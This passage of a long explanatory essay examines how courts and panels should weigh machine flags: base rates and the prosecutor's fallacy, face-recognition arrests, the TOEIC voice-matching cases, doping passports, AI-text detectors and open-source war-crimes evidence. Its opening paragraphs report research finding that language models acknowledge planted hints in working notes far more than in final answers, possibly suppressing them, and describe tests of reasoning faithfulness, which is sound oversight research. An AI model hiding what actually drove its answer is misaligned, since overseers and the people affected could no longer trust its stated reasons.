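Young also found keywords acknowledging a hint in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer would leave out much of the reasoning anyway. In either case, a tribunal should ask for the working notes and the official's exact instructions, because the final answer may omit what influenced it.

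These percentages are rough. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The tests also used multiple-choice questions with planted hints, so the rates may not hold in fraud investigations. Other researchers argue that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring a model even when it is incomplete. An investigator could treat the stated reasons as a list of facts to check, even if they are not the model's real reasons.

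Tests can also check whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes inserting errors into the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the reasoning probably did not determine the answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a test that would be easier to use in a hearing. The tester changes the factor that the model called decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the stated reason implies.

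Suppose a language model flags the woman's claim and its output lists the shared account as the reason. Her expert could remove the account from the file, change nothing else and run the model again, preferably many times because its answers may vary. If the model still flags the claim, the account was not decisive. If the flag disappears, the account mattered, but something missing from the model's explanation may have mattered too. The expert could then remove the official's comment about fraud and see whether the result changes.

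## From a machine's flag to a finding of guilt

Suppose the interpreters' body can show that its recordings are genuine, its computers worked, and its voice matcher has a low error rate on voices like the candidate's. The panel still has to decide how likely it is that she cheated. That depends partly on how common cheating was among the candidates, which the program does not measure.

### Why the same flag can be strong or weak evidence

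Bayes' rule describes how a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds. If 2% of candidates send a stand-in, the odds that a randomly chosen candidate did so are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. These are the prior odds. The posterior odds, after the flag, are

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the body tests 50,000 people over ten years, and its voice matcher flags 95% of those who cheated and 1% of those who did not. A flag is then 95 times as likely for a candidate who cheated as for one who did not, a likelihood ratio of 95.

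| | If 2% cheated | If 20% cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty candidates flagged | 950 of 1,000 | 9,500 of 10,000 |
| Innocent candidates flagged | 490 of 49,000 | 400 of 40,000 |
| Total flags | 1,440 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 66% | 96% |

The formula gives the same answers. Odds of 1 to 49 become 95 to 49, or 66%, and odds of 1 to 4 become 95 to 4, or 96%. The program is equally accurate in both columns, and the results differ only because of the base rate, the share of all candidates, flagged or not, who were guilty.

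An official commits the prosecutor's fallacy by telling the panel, "The program is wrong about only 1% of honest people, so there is a 1% chance that she is honest." The 1% is the probability that the program flags an honest person. The probability that a flagged person is honest is 34% in the left-hand column. The English Court of Appeal explained the error in *R v Doheny and Adams* (1997), using the example of a DNA profile shared by one person in a million. About 26 men in the United Kingdom would have had that profile, so a match alone would not make the odds of the defendant's guilt a million to one.

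The body will rarely know its base rate, but it could estimate one by checking the door-camera footage of a few hundred randomly chosen candidates. Relying on a high base rate raises a problem of fairness, because it counts other people's cheating against a candidate who has no way to answer it. It seems right for a panel to use the base rate when deciding how far to trust the program, but to require further evidence about the candidate herself before punishing her.

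Further evidence can make a finding much more certain. Suppose the door camera shows someone who looks unlike the candidate, and such footage is 20 times more likely if a stand-in came than if the candidate did. Multiplying odds of 95 to 49 by 20 gives about 39 to 1, or a probability of 97%. This multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, so a second voice program that misjudges the same hoarse voice adds very little.

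### Face matches from a database of millions

When police search a database, the prior odds that any one person in it is guilty are very low. Suppose a face-matching program compares a shop-camera image of a thief with ten million photographs and wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000. It will return about 100 innocent people. Even if the thief is in the database and the program finds him, he is one of about 101 matches, and if he is not in it, every match is wrong.

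Facial recognition programs often return a short list of the most similar faces, so the person at the top may look very much like the culprit but have nothing to do with the crime. Investigators usually then show a witness that person's photograph, but an identification made this way is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. A face-recognition search using a poor image from the shop's camera had returned his old driving-licence photograph. A detective then showed a photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had watched the video but had not seen the theft, so she was only comparing the same poor image with a face that a computer had selected for its resemblance to it. Her choice therefore did not independently corroborate the match. Prosecutors later dropped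 the case.

Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They first need independent evidence that links the person to the crime. A Maryland law that took effect the same year also bars police from using a match as the only basis for probable cause. Detroit's rule about line-ups matters most, because many forces already called matches "leads only" and officers could comply by getting a witness to confirm the match. New Jersey's *Arteaga* decision on disclosure concerned a similar sequence of match and line-up.

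Someone also has to do the checking that such rules require. In 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, after a facial recognition match. She spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

### English tests and the voice in 97% of cases

Britain's largest test of these ideas involved a real version of the interpreters' exam. From 2011, many foreign students had to pass an approved English test to get or extend a visa. One approved test was the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), run by the American organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS). In February 2014, the BBC's *Panorama* showed stand-ins taking the speaking test for candidates and invigilators reading out answers to the multiple-choice papers.

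ETS then searched its recordings for voices that appeared under more than one name. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) reports that the software flagged 88% of some 66,000 tests taken in Britain and abroad. Two trained listeners independently checked each match and rejected 42% of them because they had some doubt. ETS also looked at the pattern of results at each test centre and reclassified some cases to fit it. It finally labelled the 58,458 British tests as follows.

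| Label | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid (clear evidence of a stand-in) | 33,663 | 58% |
| Questionable (for example, because many other tests at the centre were invalid) | 22,476 | 39% |
| Cleared | 2,222 | 4% |

The Home Office cancelled the visas of people with invalid results and told them to leave. For two years it did so without asking an expert whether the voice evidence was sound. Five officials had visited ETS in 2014 and listened to a few recordings, but none had expertise in the technology. By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, including about 2,500 who were forcibly removed. Some may have left for other reasons.

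There was good evidence of mass fraud apart from the voices. Investigators raided test centres, and courts convicted 25 organisers. Of the people with invalid results, 92% had scored as fluent speakers, a far higher share than in comparable tests. The National Audit Office concluded that cheating had probably taken place on a large scale. But it also found anomalies that the Home Office had not investigated. About 100 people with invalid results had scored too low to study in Britain, although an expert hired to take the test should have scored well.

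Two specialists from the same firm estimated how often the voice check was wrong. The National Union of Students commissioned Philip Harrison, who suggested in 2015 that the software might err in up to 20% of cases and human listeners in up to 30%. Multiplying those two rates gives 6%, or about 2,000 wrong accusations. In 2016 the Home Office instructed Peter French, who started with a 2% error rate from a pilot on another ETS test and reasoned that the listeners would have reduced it to well under 1%. Neither man knew which software ETS had used or how accurate its listeners were, and neither heard many recordings.

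By multiplying, Harrison assumed that software and listeners fail on different pairs of voices. The US Justice Department made the same assumption about fingerprint examiners. French's estimate has a different problem. If the software was wrong only 2% of the time, the listeners must have rejected thousands of correct matches. French thought they had, because they gave candidates the benefit of the doubt. But if most of their rejections were right, the software was far worse than the pilot suggested. ETS could have found out which was true by including recordings of known speakers, but it used no control group.

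Even so, mistaken voice matches probably account for only a small share of the accusations. If the combined check wrongly flagged 3% of honest tests, and every test not labelled invalid was honest, then about 770 of roughly 25,600 honest tests were among the 33,663 labelled invalid. That would be a serious injustice to several hundred people, but cheating was so common that about 98% of the matches would still be right, which favours the Home Office.

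### Whose recording was it?

A correct match shows that one person's voice is on several recordings. To accuse a candidate, the Home Office also needed to know that she had arranged for one of those recordings to be filed under her name, which error rates for voice matching cannot show.

Three computing experts examined the records for a group of cases in 2016. *Preparing and Presenting ETS Applications* (Lewis, 2018), a barrister's guide to these cases, reproduces their findings. The audio files had no embedded data about when or where they were made, and their time stamps seemed to show when they were last copied. The file names did not identify the candidate. Test centre staff, the people most likely to be running the fraud, might sometimes have registered candidates themselves. The experts did not know how ETS had linked each test to a candidate's name.

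ETS at first refused to release recordings. When it began releasing them, some students heard a stranger's voice, which could mean either that a stand-in had taken the test or that the recording had been misfiled. One student told the auditors that the Home Office had placed his test in Leicester when he had taken it in London. He had bank records showing he was in London that day. Officials replied that this did not help him, because a stand-in could have gone to Leicester. When officials treat an alibi as consistent with guilt, an innocent person can find it very hard to answer the accusation.

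### Why the tribunal came to trust the evidence

Appeals went to specialist immigration judges, who decide cases on the balance of probabilities. In March 2016 the Upper Tribunal allowed the appeals of two former students in *SM and Qadir*. It held that the Home Office had met its evidential burden by producing enough evidence to call for an answer. But that evidence had "multiple frailties", and after hearing the students the judges decided that the Home Office had not met its legal burden of persuading them at the end of the case. *Lead ETS/TOEIC deception appeals allowed in the Upper Tribunal*, a law firm's summary, lists the main reasons: the two Home Office witnesses knew nothing about voice recognition, ETS gave no evidence, nobody had challenged Harrison's report, and the judges believed the students.

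Six years later, in *DK and RK* (2022), the tribunal called the Home Office's evidence "amply sufficient" to require a response. Over five days, it had considered much more evidence than the earlier tribunal, including French's report, an analysis of results at individual centres and material from the criminal trials. It accepted that the false positive rate might be 1% or even 3%, but found no proper basis for a higher figure. The Home Office's *Educational Testing Service ETS casework instructions* still quote the tribunal's description of the voice check as "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable".

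The tribunal's change of mind about the voice evidence is defensible, since it had an opposing expert to weigh against Harrison and strong evidence of a high base rate of cheating. Its reasoning on custody, quoted at length in the Upper Tribunal's later decision in *Varkey & Joseph* (2024), is less convincing. The judges in 2022 said that ETS administers 50 million tests a year and could not keep that work if it mixed up its candidates. They added that none of the experts had found a mix-up, and that only the candidate had a reason to insert a stand-in's answers.

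The last point has merit, because a centre that took money to provide a stand-in would want the customer who paid to pass. The other two resemble arguments that failed elsewhere. The Post Office also relied on the number of branches that used Horizon without complaint. The experts could hardly find a mix-up when the files lacked the information that would have revealed one, just as the FBI could not count fingerprint errors it never discovered.

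The tribunal also double counted some evidence. It treated widespread cheating at a test centre as a reason to believe the result against each person who sat there. But ETS had already used the pattern at each centre to reclassify some individual tests, so the pattern and the individual results are not fully independent. Nobody could tell the auditors how many tests had been reclassified this way. Undercover film, police raids and confessions don't depend on ETS's classifications, so a tribunal should give them more weight than a centre's percentage of invalid tests.

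*Varkey & Joseph* concerned a married couple from India. The husband, a nurse with a degree in English literature, denied using a stand-in. His lawyers relied on new evidence about "hidden rooms" at some centres, where stand-ins sat the test out of sight while the candidates pretended to type. In one possible version, a centre could run the same test in two rooms and upload only the stand-ins' answers, so an honest candidate would never know. ETS staff had suspected this at one college and had managed to run a session from three computers at once with a single code.

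The Upper Tribunal accepted that hidden rooms existed but regarded the version in which candidates did not know about the cheating as close to speculation. "That something is possible is not to say it is probable," it said. It also rejected a comparison with Horizon, because there was no evidence that faults in ETS's systems had attributed tests to the wrong people, and much evidence that centres and candidates had cheated together. The distinction is fair on whether fraud took place, since in the Horizon cases there was often no independent sign that anyone had stolen anything. But sub-postmasters also had no evidence of bugs until a court made Fujitsu's error logs available.

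The consequences are clearest in the case of Md Aktaruzzaman, a Bangladeshi student whose appeal the Upper Tribunal (2025) dismissed in September. The Home Office's evidence specific to him was the word "invalid" beside his name on a spreadsheet. He had passed the speaking test at another college a few weeks before the disputed one, and had to repeat it only because he had failed the accompanying writing test. His solicitors sent ETS 34 questions about custody and related matters, and ETS's lawyers replied that they could not help further.

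The judges agreed that this put him in a difficult position, and said they might have weighed some of the evidence differently from the judge below. But they held that ETS's silence could not help him, because he had to rely on the evidence he could obtain. They also declined to infer anything from the silence of a company that was not a party to the case. This is hard to reconcile with the disclosure cases. The Home Office chose to rely on ETS's finding, so it could reasonably bear the risk that ETS would refuse to explain it. The decision does help later appellants by confirming that judges may depart from the earlier findings of fact if someone shows that those findings are unreliable.

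By 2019, people with invalid or questionable results had won about 40% of their first appeals, but many won on human-rights grounds, such as having a British child, so this figure is not an error rate. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals that it lost, and found that the person had proved innocence in 17% and that cheating was "not proven" in 57%. Officials are still dealing with these cases, and UK Visas and Immigration last updated its *Educational Testing Service caseworker guidance* (2020) in April 2026.

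### Blood profiles and betting odds

Sports bodies have had to decide what should happen between a statistical flag and a charge. Since 2009 the World Anti-Doping Agency has had rules for an athlete biological passport, which tracks an athlete's blood over time instead of looking for a drug. Laboratories measure values such as haemoglobin and the share of young red cells. A program starts with the range found in the general population and narrows it as the athlete's own results come in. It flags a profile that falls outside the range expected for 99% of comparable clean athletes.

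One clean profile in 100 should fall outside the range by chance. If the agencies test 10,000 clean athletes, they should expect about 100 false flags, so the rules do not allow anyone to charge an athlete on a flag alone.

1. A specialist who does not know the athlete's name reviews the profile. Illness, altitude, dehydration or a badly transported sample might explain it.
2. If the specialist thinks doping is likely, two more experts review the profile. All three must agree that doping is highly likely and that other causes are unlikely.
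3. The experts study a fuller file, with laboratory records and the athlete's competition dates. A blood value that rises just before a major race supports a doping explanation better than one that rises at random.
4. The athlete receives the file and can offer an explanation. The case goes ahead only if the experts still agree unanimously after reading it.

These steps guard against the prosecutor's fallacy, because the experts have to ask both how rarely a clean athlete would produce the profile and how well doping explains it. The experts can still be wrong, because a rare disease may explain a rare profile better than doping does. In 2009, before the passport rules were in full use, the German speed skater Claudia Pechstein received a two-year ban for abnormal blood values, although she had never failed a drug test. Specialists later concluded that she had an inherited blood condition,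 and in 2015 Germany's Olympic confederation said the ban had been wrong.

UEFA, which governs European football, uses a betting monitor run by the company Sportradar. The program calculates how the odds on a match should move and flags large deviations. Sportradar's analysts then look for innocent explanations, such as an injury or a rumour about the team, and review how the match unfolded. If they find no innocent explanation, they write a report.

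UEFA excluded the Albanian club Skënderbeu from the 2016–17 Champions League after the monitor flagged more than 50 of its matches. In *Skënderbeu v UEFA* (2016), the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the exclusion. The panel accepted the monitor's reports as valuable evidence but said the betting figures needed support from other evidence. It found that support in the analysts' assessments and the players' actions on the pitch, and was comfortably satisfied that the club had been involved in match-fixing. The court later upheld a ten-year ban in a second case.

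Odds can show that somebody expected a particular result, but not who arranged it. The opposing team or a referee might have done so, though a run of more than 50 matches against different opponents makes that less likely. The club reasonably objected that much of the supporting evidence came through the same analysts who had already judged the betting suspicious. Passport experts are more independent of the program because they do not work for its makers.

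### Essays that a detector attributes to AI

Universities face this problem with far less evidence. An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Early detectors mostly measured how predictable the words were, while newer ones are trained on large collections of human and machine writing to distinguish between the two.

Predictable wording is also common among people writing in a second language. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of these essays to AI, compared with about 5% of essays by American schoolchildren.

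The best commercial products have since improved greatly. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on nearly 2,000 human passages and machine-written counterparts. The best, Pangram, made almost no errors on medium and long texts. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged at least 30% of the human-written texts. Universities therefore need to know which detector produced a score.

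Most of the recent figures on non-native writers come from the companies that sell the detectors. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, reported in 2023 that it wrongly flagged 1.4% of longer texts by English learners and 1.3% of those by native speakers. GPTZero has reported wrongly flagging one of the 91 essays from Liang's study, or 1.1%. With so few essays, the true rate could still be about 5%. The essays have also been public since 2023, so developers have had time to adjust their products to them.

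Even a 1% false-positive rate matters when a university checks every essay. A student who submits 30 honest essays during a degree would have about a 26% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose natural style resembles a model's may be flagged repeatedly. A disciplinary panel could easily mistake those repeated flags for corroboration.

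The accusation also often goes beyond what the detector can measure. In a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, 88% of British undergraduates said they had used generative AI for assessments, but only 18% had put AI-written text directly into their work. Many courses allow AI help with grammar or planning. A detector score of 80% does not show whether a student had a chatbot write her essay or used it to polish her own writing.

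Several universities have stopped using AI-writing detectors. The broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded almost 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. Investigators dismissed roughly a quarter of the cases. Some students had to hand over notes and internet search histories to clear themselves. The university stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025. The University of Cape Town did the same in October, and Curtin University in Perth switched it off from January 2026.

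In England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator reviews complaints from students who have exhausted their university's procedures. It expects the university to prove misconduct. In the AI cases it published in July 2025, it upheld some complaints and rejected others. Its decisions depended on how carefully the university had considered the evidence and whether the student had a fair chance to respond, rather than on a general rule for or against detectors.

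In early 2026 a New York judge annulled Adelphi University's finding that a first-year student, Orion Newby, had used AI to write a history essay. Turnitin had flagged the essay, but other detectors had classified it as human-written. The judge found that the university had no valid basis for its decision and told it to clear Newby's record.

In the other case, from November 2024, a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to make a high school change a pupil's grade. After Turnitin flagged the pupil's work, a teacher checked the document's revision history. He had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while classmates had spent seven to nine hours in theirs, and large passages had appeared all at once. The work also cited books that did not exist, so the school had little need to rely on the flag when it punished him.

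### When human review is a real check

In all these systems, a person reviews the computer's finding before anyone is penalized. In Massachusetts the teacher obtained facts that the detector did not have and that could have cleared the pupil. If the revision history had shown eight hours of typing and deleting, the case would probably have ended there. The contractor who picked out Robert Williams had no information beyond the blurry video, so her agreement with the computer should have counted for almost nothing.

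The TOEIC listeners fall somewhere in between. They rejected 42% of the matches, so they were not simply approving the software's output. They worked in pairs, and each listener had to reach a view independently. But they knew that the software had already matched the voices, and they had a huge number of recordings to check.

The listeners' training was also short. In the Upper Tribunal's *Mohd Nawaz, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State* (2017), the judge noted that ETS typically gave them two or three days of training, followed by a period with a mentor. Harrison would have expected a master's degree and a year or two of forensic practice. French thought the training far from ideal but relevant, and pointed out that some listeners had long experience of foreign accents. The judge accepted the listeners' check as an adequate basis for the Home Office's decision.

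Later research gives more reason for caution. Biometric Update's *Voice biometrics software outperforms humans in courtroom setting* describes a 2022 study in which listeners identified unfamiliar speakers less accurately than forensic software did. An inaccurate listener can still be useful if she can only reject a match, because each rejection spares someone an accusation. But a tribunal told that two people confirmed a match may mistake their agreement for strong new evidence.

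The listeners also left no visible notes. The judge in *Nawaz* thought this did not make the process unfair, because ETS had offered the applicant a copy of the recording. But the recording is a poor substitute for notes when the charge is that someone else took the test. If the voice is not his, the recording seems to confirm the accusation, even if ETS filed it under the wrong name. His expert would need the other recordings that supposedly contained the same voice, and the listeners' reasons for matching them.

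People's skill at recognizing machine-generated text can be measured, and it varies with experience. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, gave 300 articles to five people who often used language models for writing. Their majority verdict was wrong about only one article. People with little experience of such models did much worse. A university that says "an academic reviewed the flag" has therefore told the student little unless it knows how good that academic is at recognizing machine-generated text.

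The interpreters' body could test the officials who review the program's flags. It could take 100 pairs of recordings that the program wrongly flagged, all from candidates whose identity the body has confirmed in person, and mix them into the officials' ordinary work without telling them. If the officials reject 90 of the flags, the review removes most of the program's mistakes. The panel should give no weight to their signatures on real cases if they instead confirm 90 as fraud.

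## What open-source investigators do to make findings stand up

Investigators of war crimes often cannot visit the scene or seize phones, and years may pass before a court gives them authority to start. Many rely on open-source investigation, which establishes facts from public material such as online videos, social media posts, satellite images and company registers. The main guide to this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley.

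Under the Protocol, information is open if any member of the public can observe, buy or request it without special legal status or unauthorised access. A video on a public page is open, but one that an investigator gets by messaging the person who filmed it is not.

The interpreters' professional body made its own recordings, so it could log the time and place of each one from the start. Open-source investigators usually find a copy that a stranger posted, often after a platform has compressed it and removed the time and location data. They then have to reconstruct those details.

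### Six phases from a search to a finding

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a rocket hit a hospital in a town she cannot enter. The Protocol divides her work into six phases, which she may repeat many times as new leads appear.

1. **Inquiry.** She writes down her question, what she knows and what she is assuming. She searches in the local languages and logs the terms and search engines that led to useful material.
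2. **Preliminary assessment.** Before saving a video, she considers whether it is relevant, whether the source looks plausible and whether the platform is likely to delete it. Graphic footage is often the most valuable and the first to disappear.
3. **Collection.** She saves the web address, the page's underlying code, a dated screenshot and the video itself, along with any comments that help to explain it. She also computes a hash.
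4. **Preservation.** She stores one copy untouched and works on another. The Protocol passes on the advice of computing specialists to keep at least three copies, on two types of storage, with one in a different place.
5. **Verification.** She checks the source, the file and what the video shows, and compares the results.
6. **Analysis.** She combines the verified items into a map or timeline, which may reveal a gap and start a new search.

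An investigator's logs are useful later because a court may call her, or the head of her team, to explain how she found a video and why she trusted it.

### Verifying a video of a missile launcher

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The next day Ukraine's interior ministry published a short video of a lorry carrying a Buk mobile anti-aircraft missile launcher, which seemed to be missing one missile.

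There was reason to be cautious about the source, because Ukraine was fighting the Russian-backed separatists whom the video implicated. To decide how suspicious to be, investigators look at a source's affiliations and earlier posts, and search for older copies of the footage. A partisan source can still publish a genuine video.

Russia's defence ministry said a roadside billboard showed that the lorry was in Krasnoarmiisk, a town the Ukrainian government held. But volunteer researchers compared the billboard and other landmarks with pictures of the area and placed the lorry in Luhansk, which the separatists held. Matching visible features to a map or satellite image is called geolocation. An analyst should match several features and their arrangement, since many towns have similar billboards.

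Shadows can show the time of day. Suppose a man 1.75 metres tall in a video casts a shadow 3.5 metres long on level ground. The sun is then about 27 degrees above the horizon, because the tangent of that angle is 1.75 ÷ 3.5. In Luhansk on 18 July the sun is at that height at about 7.35 a.m. and again at about 5.20 p.m. The direction of the shadow shows which time is right, because morning shadows point roughly west. Shadows are much less help with the date, because the same shadow would appear at nearly the same hour a day earlier and again in late May. The investigator would therefore also check the weather, the state of the crops or the date of the first upload.

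The Luhansk video became more useful when investigators compared it with others. According to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the judges saw the launcher carrying four missiles in a video recorded in Makiivka, on the way to the launch area. In the Luhansk video, from early the next morning, one missile was missing. Two launchers can look alike, so the court relied on a witness, intercepted calls and phone-mast data to conclude that both videos showed the same one. Experts found no sign of tampering in the launcher images, but the court described the images' place and time as verified only "to the extent possible".

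### What the Dutch court accepted in the MH17 case

Photographs of a smoke trail helped the court to locate the launch site. Investigators interviewed a photographer who had taken his from a balcony in the town of Torez, and forensic scientists examined the pictures, the camera and its memory card. The Dutch weather institute checked the time. Two more photographs came from the internet. Nobody has identified the person who took them, but their viewpoint was traced from the landscape to a block of flats in Snizhne. Each set of pictures gave only a direction, and the two directions crossed slightly west of the village of Pervomaiskyi.

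A witness known as M58, who had served with the separatists near that spot, said he saw the missile rise and then saw a launcher with one missile missing. His accounts varied on times and distances, so the judges gave those details little weight but believed him about the launch. Satellite images showed that a dark patch and tracks more than three metres wide had appeared in a field there between 16 and 20 July. Investigators also found parts of a Buk missile embedded in the wreckage.

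The defence objected that much of the evidence had come from or through Ukraine's security service. The court replied that prosecutors had identified this material and checked it themselves. It also considered it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so much evidence, of so many kinds, so quickly and without leaving a trace. That reasoning is persuasive when the items come from different people and devices, but it would mean little if they were all copies of one video.

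The defence took its alternative launch site from Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk. The judges accepted that the company had expertise but not that it was independent, so they required its findings to be completely clear, transparent and verifiable. The company instead cited its long experience and its own reports. An American firm's reports for the defence mostly repeated the same conclusions without new research, and the court gave them hardly any weight.

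The court convicted three men in their absence. It had no doubt about which weapon was used or which field it was fired from, but it acquitted the fourth man, Oleg Pulatov, because prosecutors had not proved that he contributed to the missile's use. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing of the aircraft, a ruling that did not require proof of any individual's role.

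The BBC's *MH17* describes how the investigative group Bellingcat searched soldiers' social media posts and identified links to a Russian missile brigade. Official investigators could add intercepted calls, sworn testimony and laboratory tests, so much of the MH17 evidence was not open-source. The judgment therefore shows that courts can use public footage as part of a large body of evidence, but it is little guide to whether they would convict on footage alone.

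### The Al-Werfalli warrant

In August 2017 the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued a warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of killing 33 people or ordering their deaths. The ICC's *Warrant of Arrest* (2017) describes seven filmed incidents. The last video shows Al-Werfalli reading out an execution order on 17 July 2017 and then directing men who shoot kneeling prisoners. The footage appeared on social media six days later, and data suggested that it was uploaded in the Benghazi area.

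Bellingcat's *How a Werfalli Execution Site Was Geolocated* (2017) calls the ICC's arrest warrant for Al-Werfalli the court's first based solely on social media evidence. Videos were central, but the judges also listed witness interviews, internal orders and reports by other organisations. They needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" that he had committed the crimes, a far lower standard than conviction requires.

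9BR Chambers' *Social Media Content Used as Evidence in ICC Arrest Warrant* notes that the judges did not explain how anyone had verified the videos. Opinio Juris' *And So It Begins… Social Media Evidence In An ICC Arrest Warrant* (2017) adds that it was unclear whether the brigade or someone else had posted some of them. Bellingcat's volunteers had located four of the seven sites by October, after the judges issued the warrant. A trial would have tested the videos' origin and verification, but gunmen killed Al-Werfalli in 2021. The court has since unsealed a warrant for another Libyan, Saif Sneidel, over three executions in the same area and period. If the court tries him, the defence may be able to challenge this kind of footage properly.

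### Recording evidence with the eyeWitness app

The eyeWitness to Atrocities app is designed to make footage verifiable from the moment it is filmed. The phone records the time and location along with the picture, and the app sends the file to secure storage. TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities* explains that safe collection achieves little unless the rest of the chain of custody is secure.

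In September 2018 a military tribunal in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, convicted two militia commanders of murder and torture as crimes against humanity and sentenced them to life. WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo* says it was the first Congolese trial to use video as incriminating evidence. WITNESS had worked on the case with TRIAL International and the app's makers, so it had an interest in presenting the footage as important. In *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time*, a TRIAL official says pictures may be the only way for judges to see a distant crime scene, which is a plausible reason for the footage's value.

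The massacres took place in 2012, three years before the app existed, so its pictures could show traces such as injuries and graves but not the attacks themselves. The prosecution needed victims and other witnesses to identify the attackers. The app can establish when and where someone took a picture, but not who caused what it shows.

### Linking a phone or an account to a person

A bomb in Beirut killed Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon, in 2005. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, a UN-backed court, tried four men for it in their absence. Prosecutors mapped more than 50 phones, and the presiding judge said that without the telecommunications evidence "there was no case against the accused", as Courthouse News reports. Phone companies supplied these records, so they were not open-source, but investigators who trace a crime to a social media account must still link the account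 to a person, as prosecutors had to do with the phones.

Call records show which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. If eight new phones call only each other, follow a politician's car for weeks and go silent just before a bomb explodes, the records are good evidence that the users worked together, even if nobody knows their names. Prosecutors in Beirut identified several networks in roughly this way and labelled them by colour. They said the assassination team had used the Red one.

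To identify a phone's user, investigators needed other evidence, such as subscriber details, documents, witnesses and co-location, where a secret phone keeps appearing near another phone that the suspect is known to use. Subscriber details are of little use if someone bought the SIM card under a false name, and co-location may not distinguish the suspect from a driver or brother who travels with him.

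The trial judges were satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that Salim Ayyash had used a phone that prosecutors considered critical to the attack, according to Reuters' *Hariri tribunal judge defendant Ayyash was Hezbollah member used phone* (2020). They convicted him and acquitted the other three defendants. In 2022 appeal judges convicted two of those three, Hassan Merhi and Hussein Oneissi. The appeal judges found that the trial judges had wrongly assessed circumstantial evidence that consisted almost entirely of phone records, according to Cyprus Mail's *Lebanon tribunal convicts another two men for 2005 Hariri bombing* (2022). Naharnet's *STL Reverses Acquittals of Merhi and Oneissi in Hariri Case* reports that the appeal judges relied on calls in the hours after the killing and on the two men discarding their phones at the same time. The two panels reached opposite verdicts on Merhi and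 Oneissi without disagreeing about which phones had called each other.

On 24 July 2025 the ICC convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona of war crimes and crimes against humanity in the Central African Republic. Opinio Juris' *Digital Evidence Before the ICC* (2025) counts about 943 Facebook-related items and 104 items related to call records that the judges recognised as formally submitted, which did not settle how much weight the items would carry. Some of the Facebook items were private messages, which are closed information under the Protocol, and others were screenshots of public posts.

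In a hearing transcript from the ICC (2024), an expert says that a file described as one phone's call records contained the records of several phones, and that someone had probably combined them later. A log of how the file was made would have shown whether that happened.

### Where machine learning helps and what it needs

Human rights groups hold far more footage than people can watch. Software can search an archive for similar scenes, transcribe speech, look for a face or pick out a type of weapon. The VFRAME project, for example, worked with the Syrian Archive to train detectors for a particular cluster munition in videos of the war.

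Under the Berkeley Protocol's cycle, a hit of this kind is the start of an inquiry. A person still has to watch the video, identify the munition from its shape and markings, and verify the place and date. The Protocol also sets conditions for using automated tools:

- Investigators must understand the tool, and they or its developers must be able to explain it in court.
- They record its name, its version and what they entered into it.
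- They document any processing of the working copy.
- They consider who owns and funds the tool, whether anyone has audited it independently, and who can see the data.

The requirement is stricter for faces. A forensic expert should identify them, whether with facial recognition or by eye, because untrained people often get it wrong. The risk of a false match grows with the size of the archive, as it does with police databases.

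Investigators need to check machine transcripts against the audio. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, contained phrases or whole sentences that no one had said in about 1% of the recordings they tested. A false order to shoot could change a case, so someone who speaks the dialect should listen to any important passage.

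A good log might record that version 2.1 of a detector searched 40,000 videos at a threshold of 0.8 and flagged 212, of which analysts confirmed nine. The analysts should then state in the report how confident they are and why. The Protocol requires investigators to disclose gaps and uncertainties, although it sets no numerical scale. An explanation such as "We are highly confident because the tail fins and serial number are visible" gives readers something to check, whereas "The detector scored this frame 0.93" describes only the program's output.

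Missed items matter too, especially if they could help the accused. The investigator could watch 300 randomly chosen unflagged videos. If none shows the munition, up to 1% of all the unflagged videos could still show it, by the same arithmetic that applies to 300 error-free trials of a voice matcher. That would be almost 400 of the 39,788. She could reasonably use the detector to find examples, but she shouldn't claim that the archive contains only nine.

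### Cybercheck's unverifiable locations

The Canadian company Global Intelligence sold a product called Cybercheck to American police forces. It was supposed to find a suspect's "cyber profile" in open-source data and show which wireless devices the profile had interacted with, and therefore where the person had been. WIRED reports that prices started at $309 a case. The founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the process was fully automated once an investigator entered the basic details of a case.

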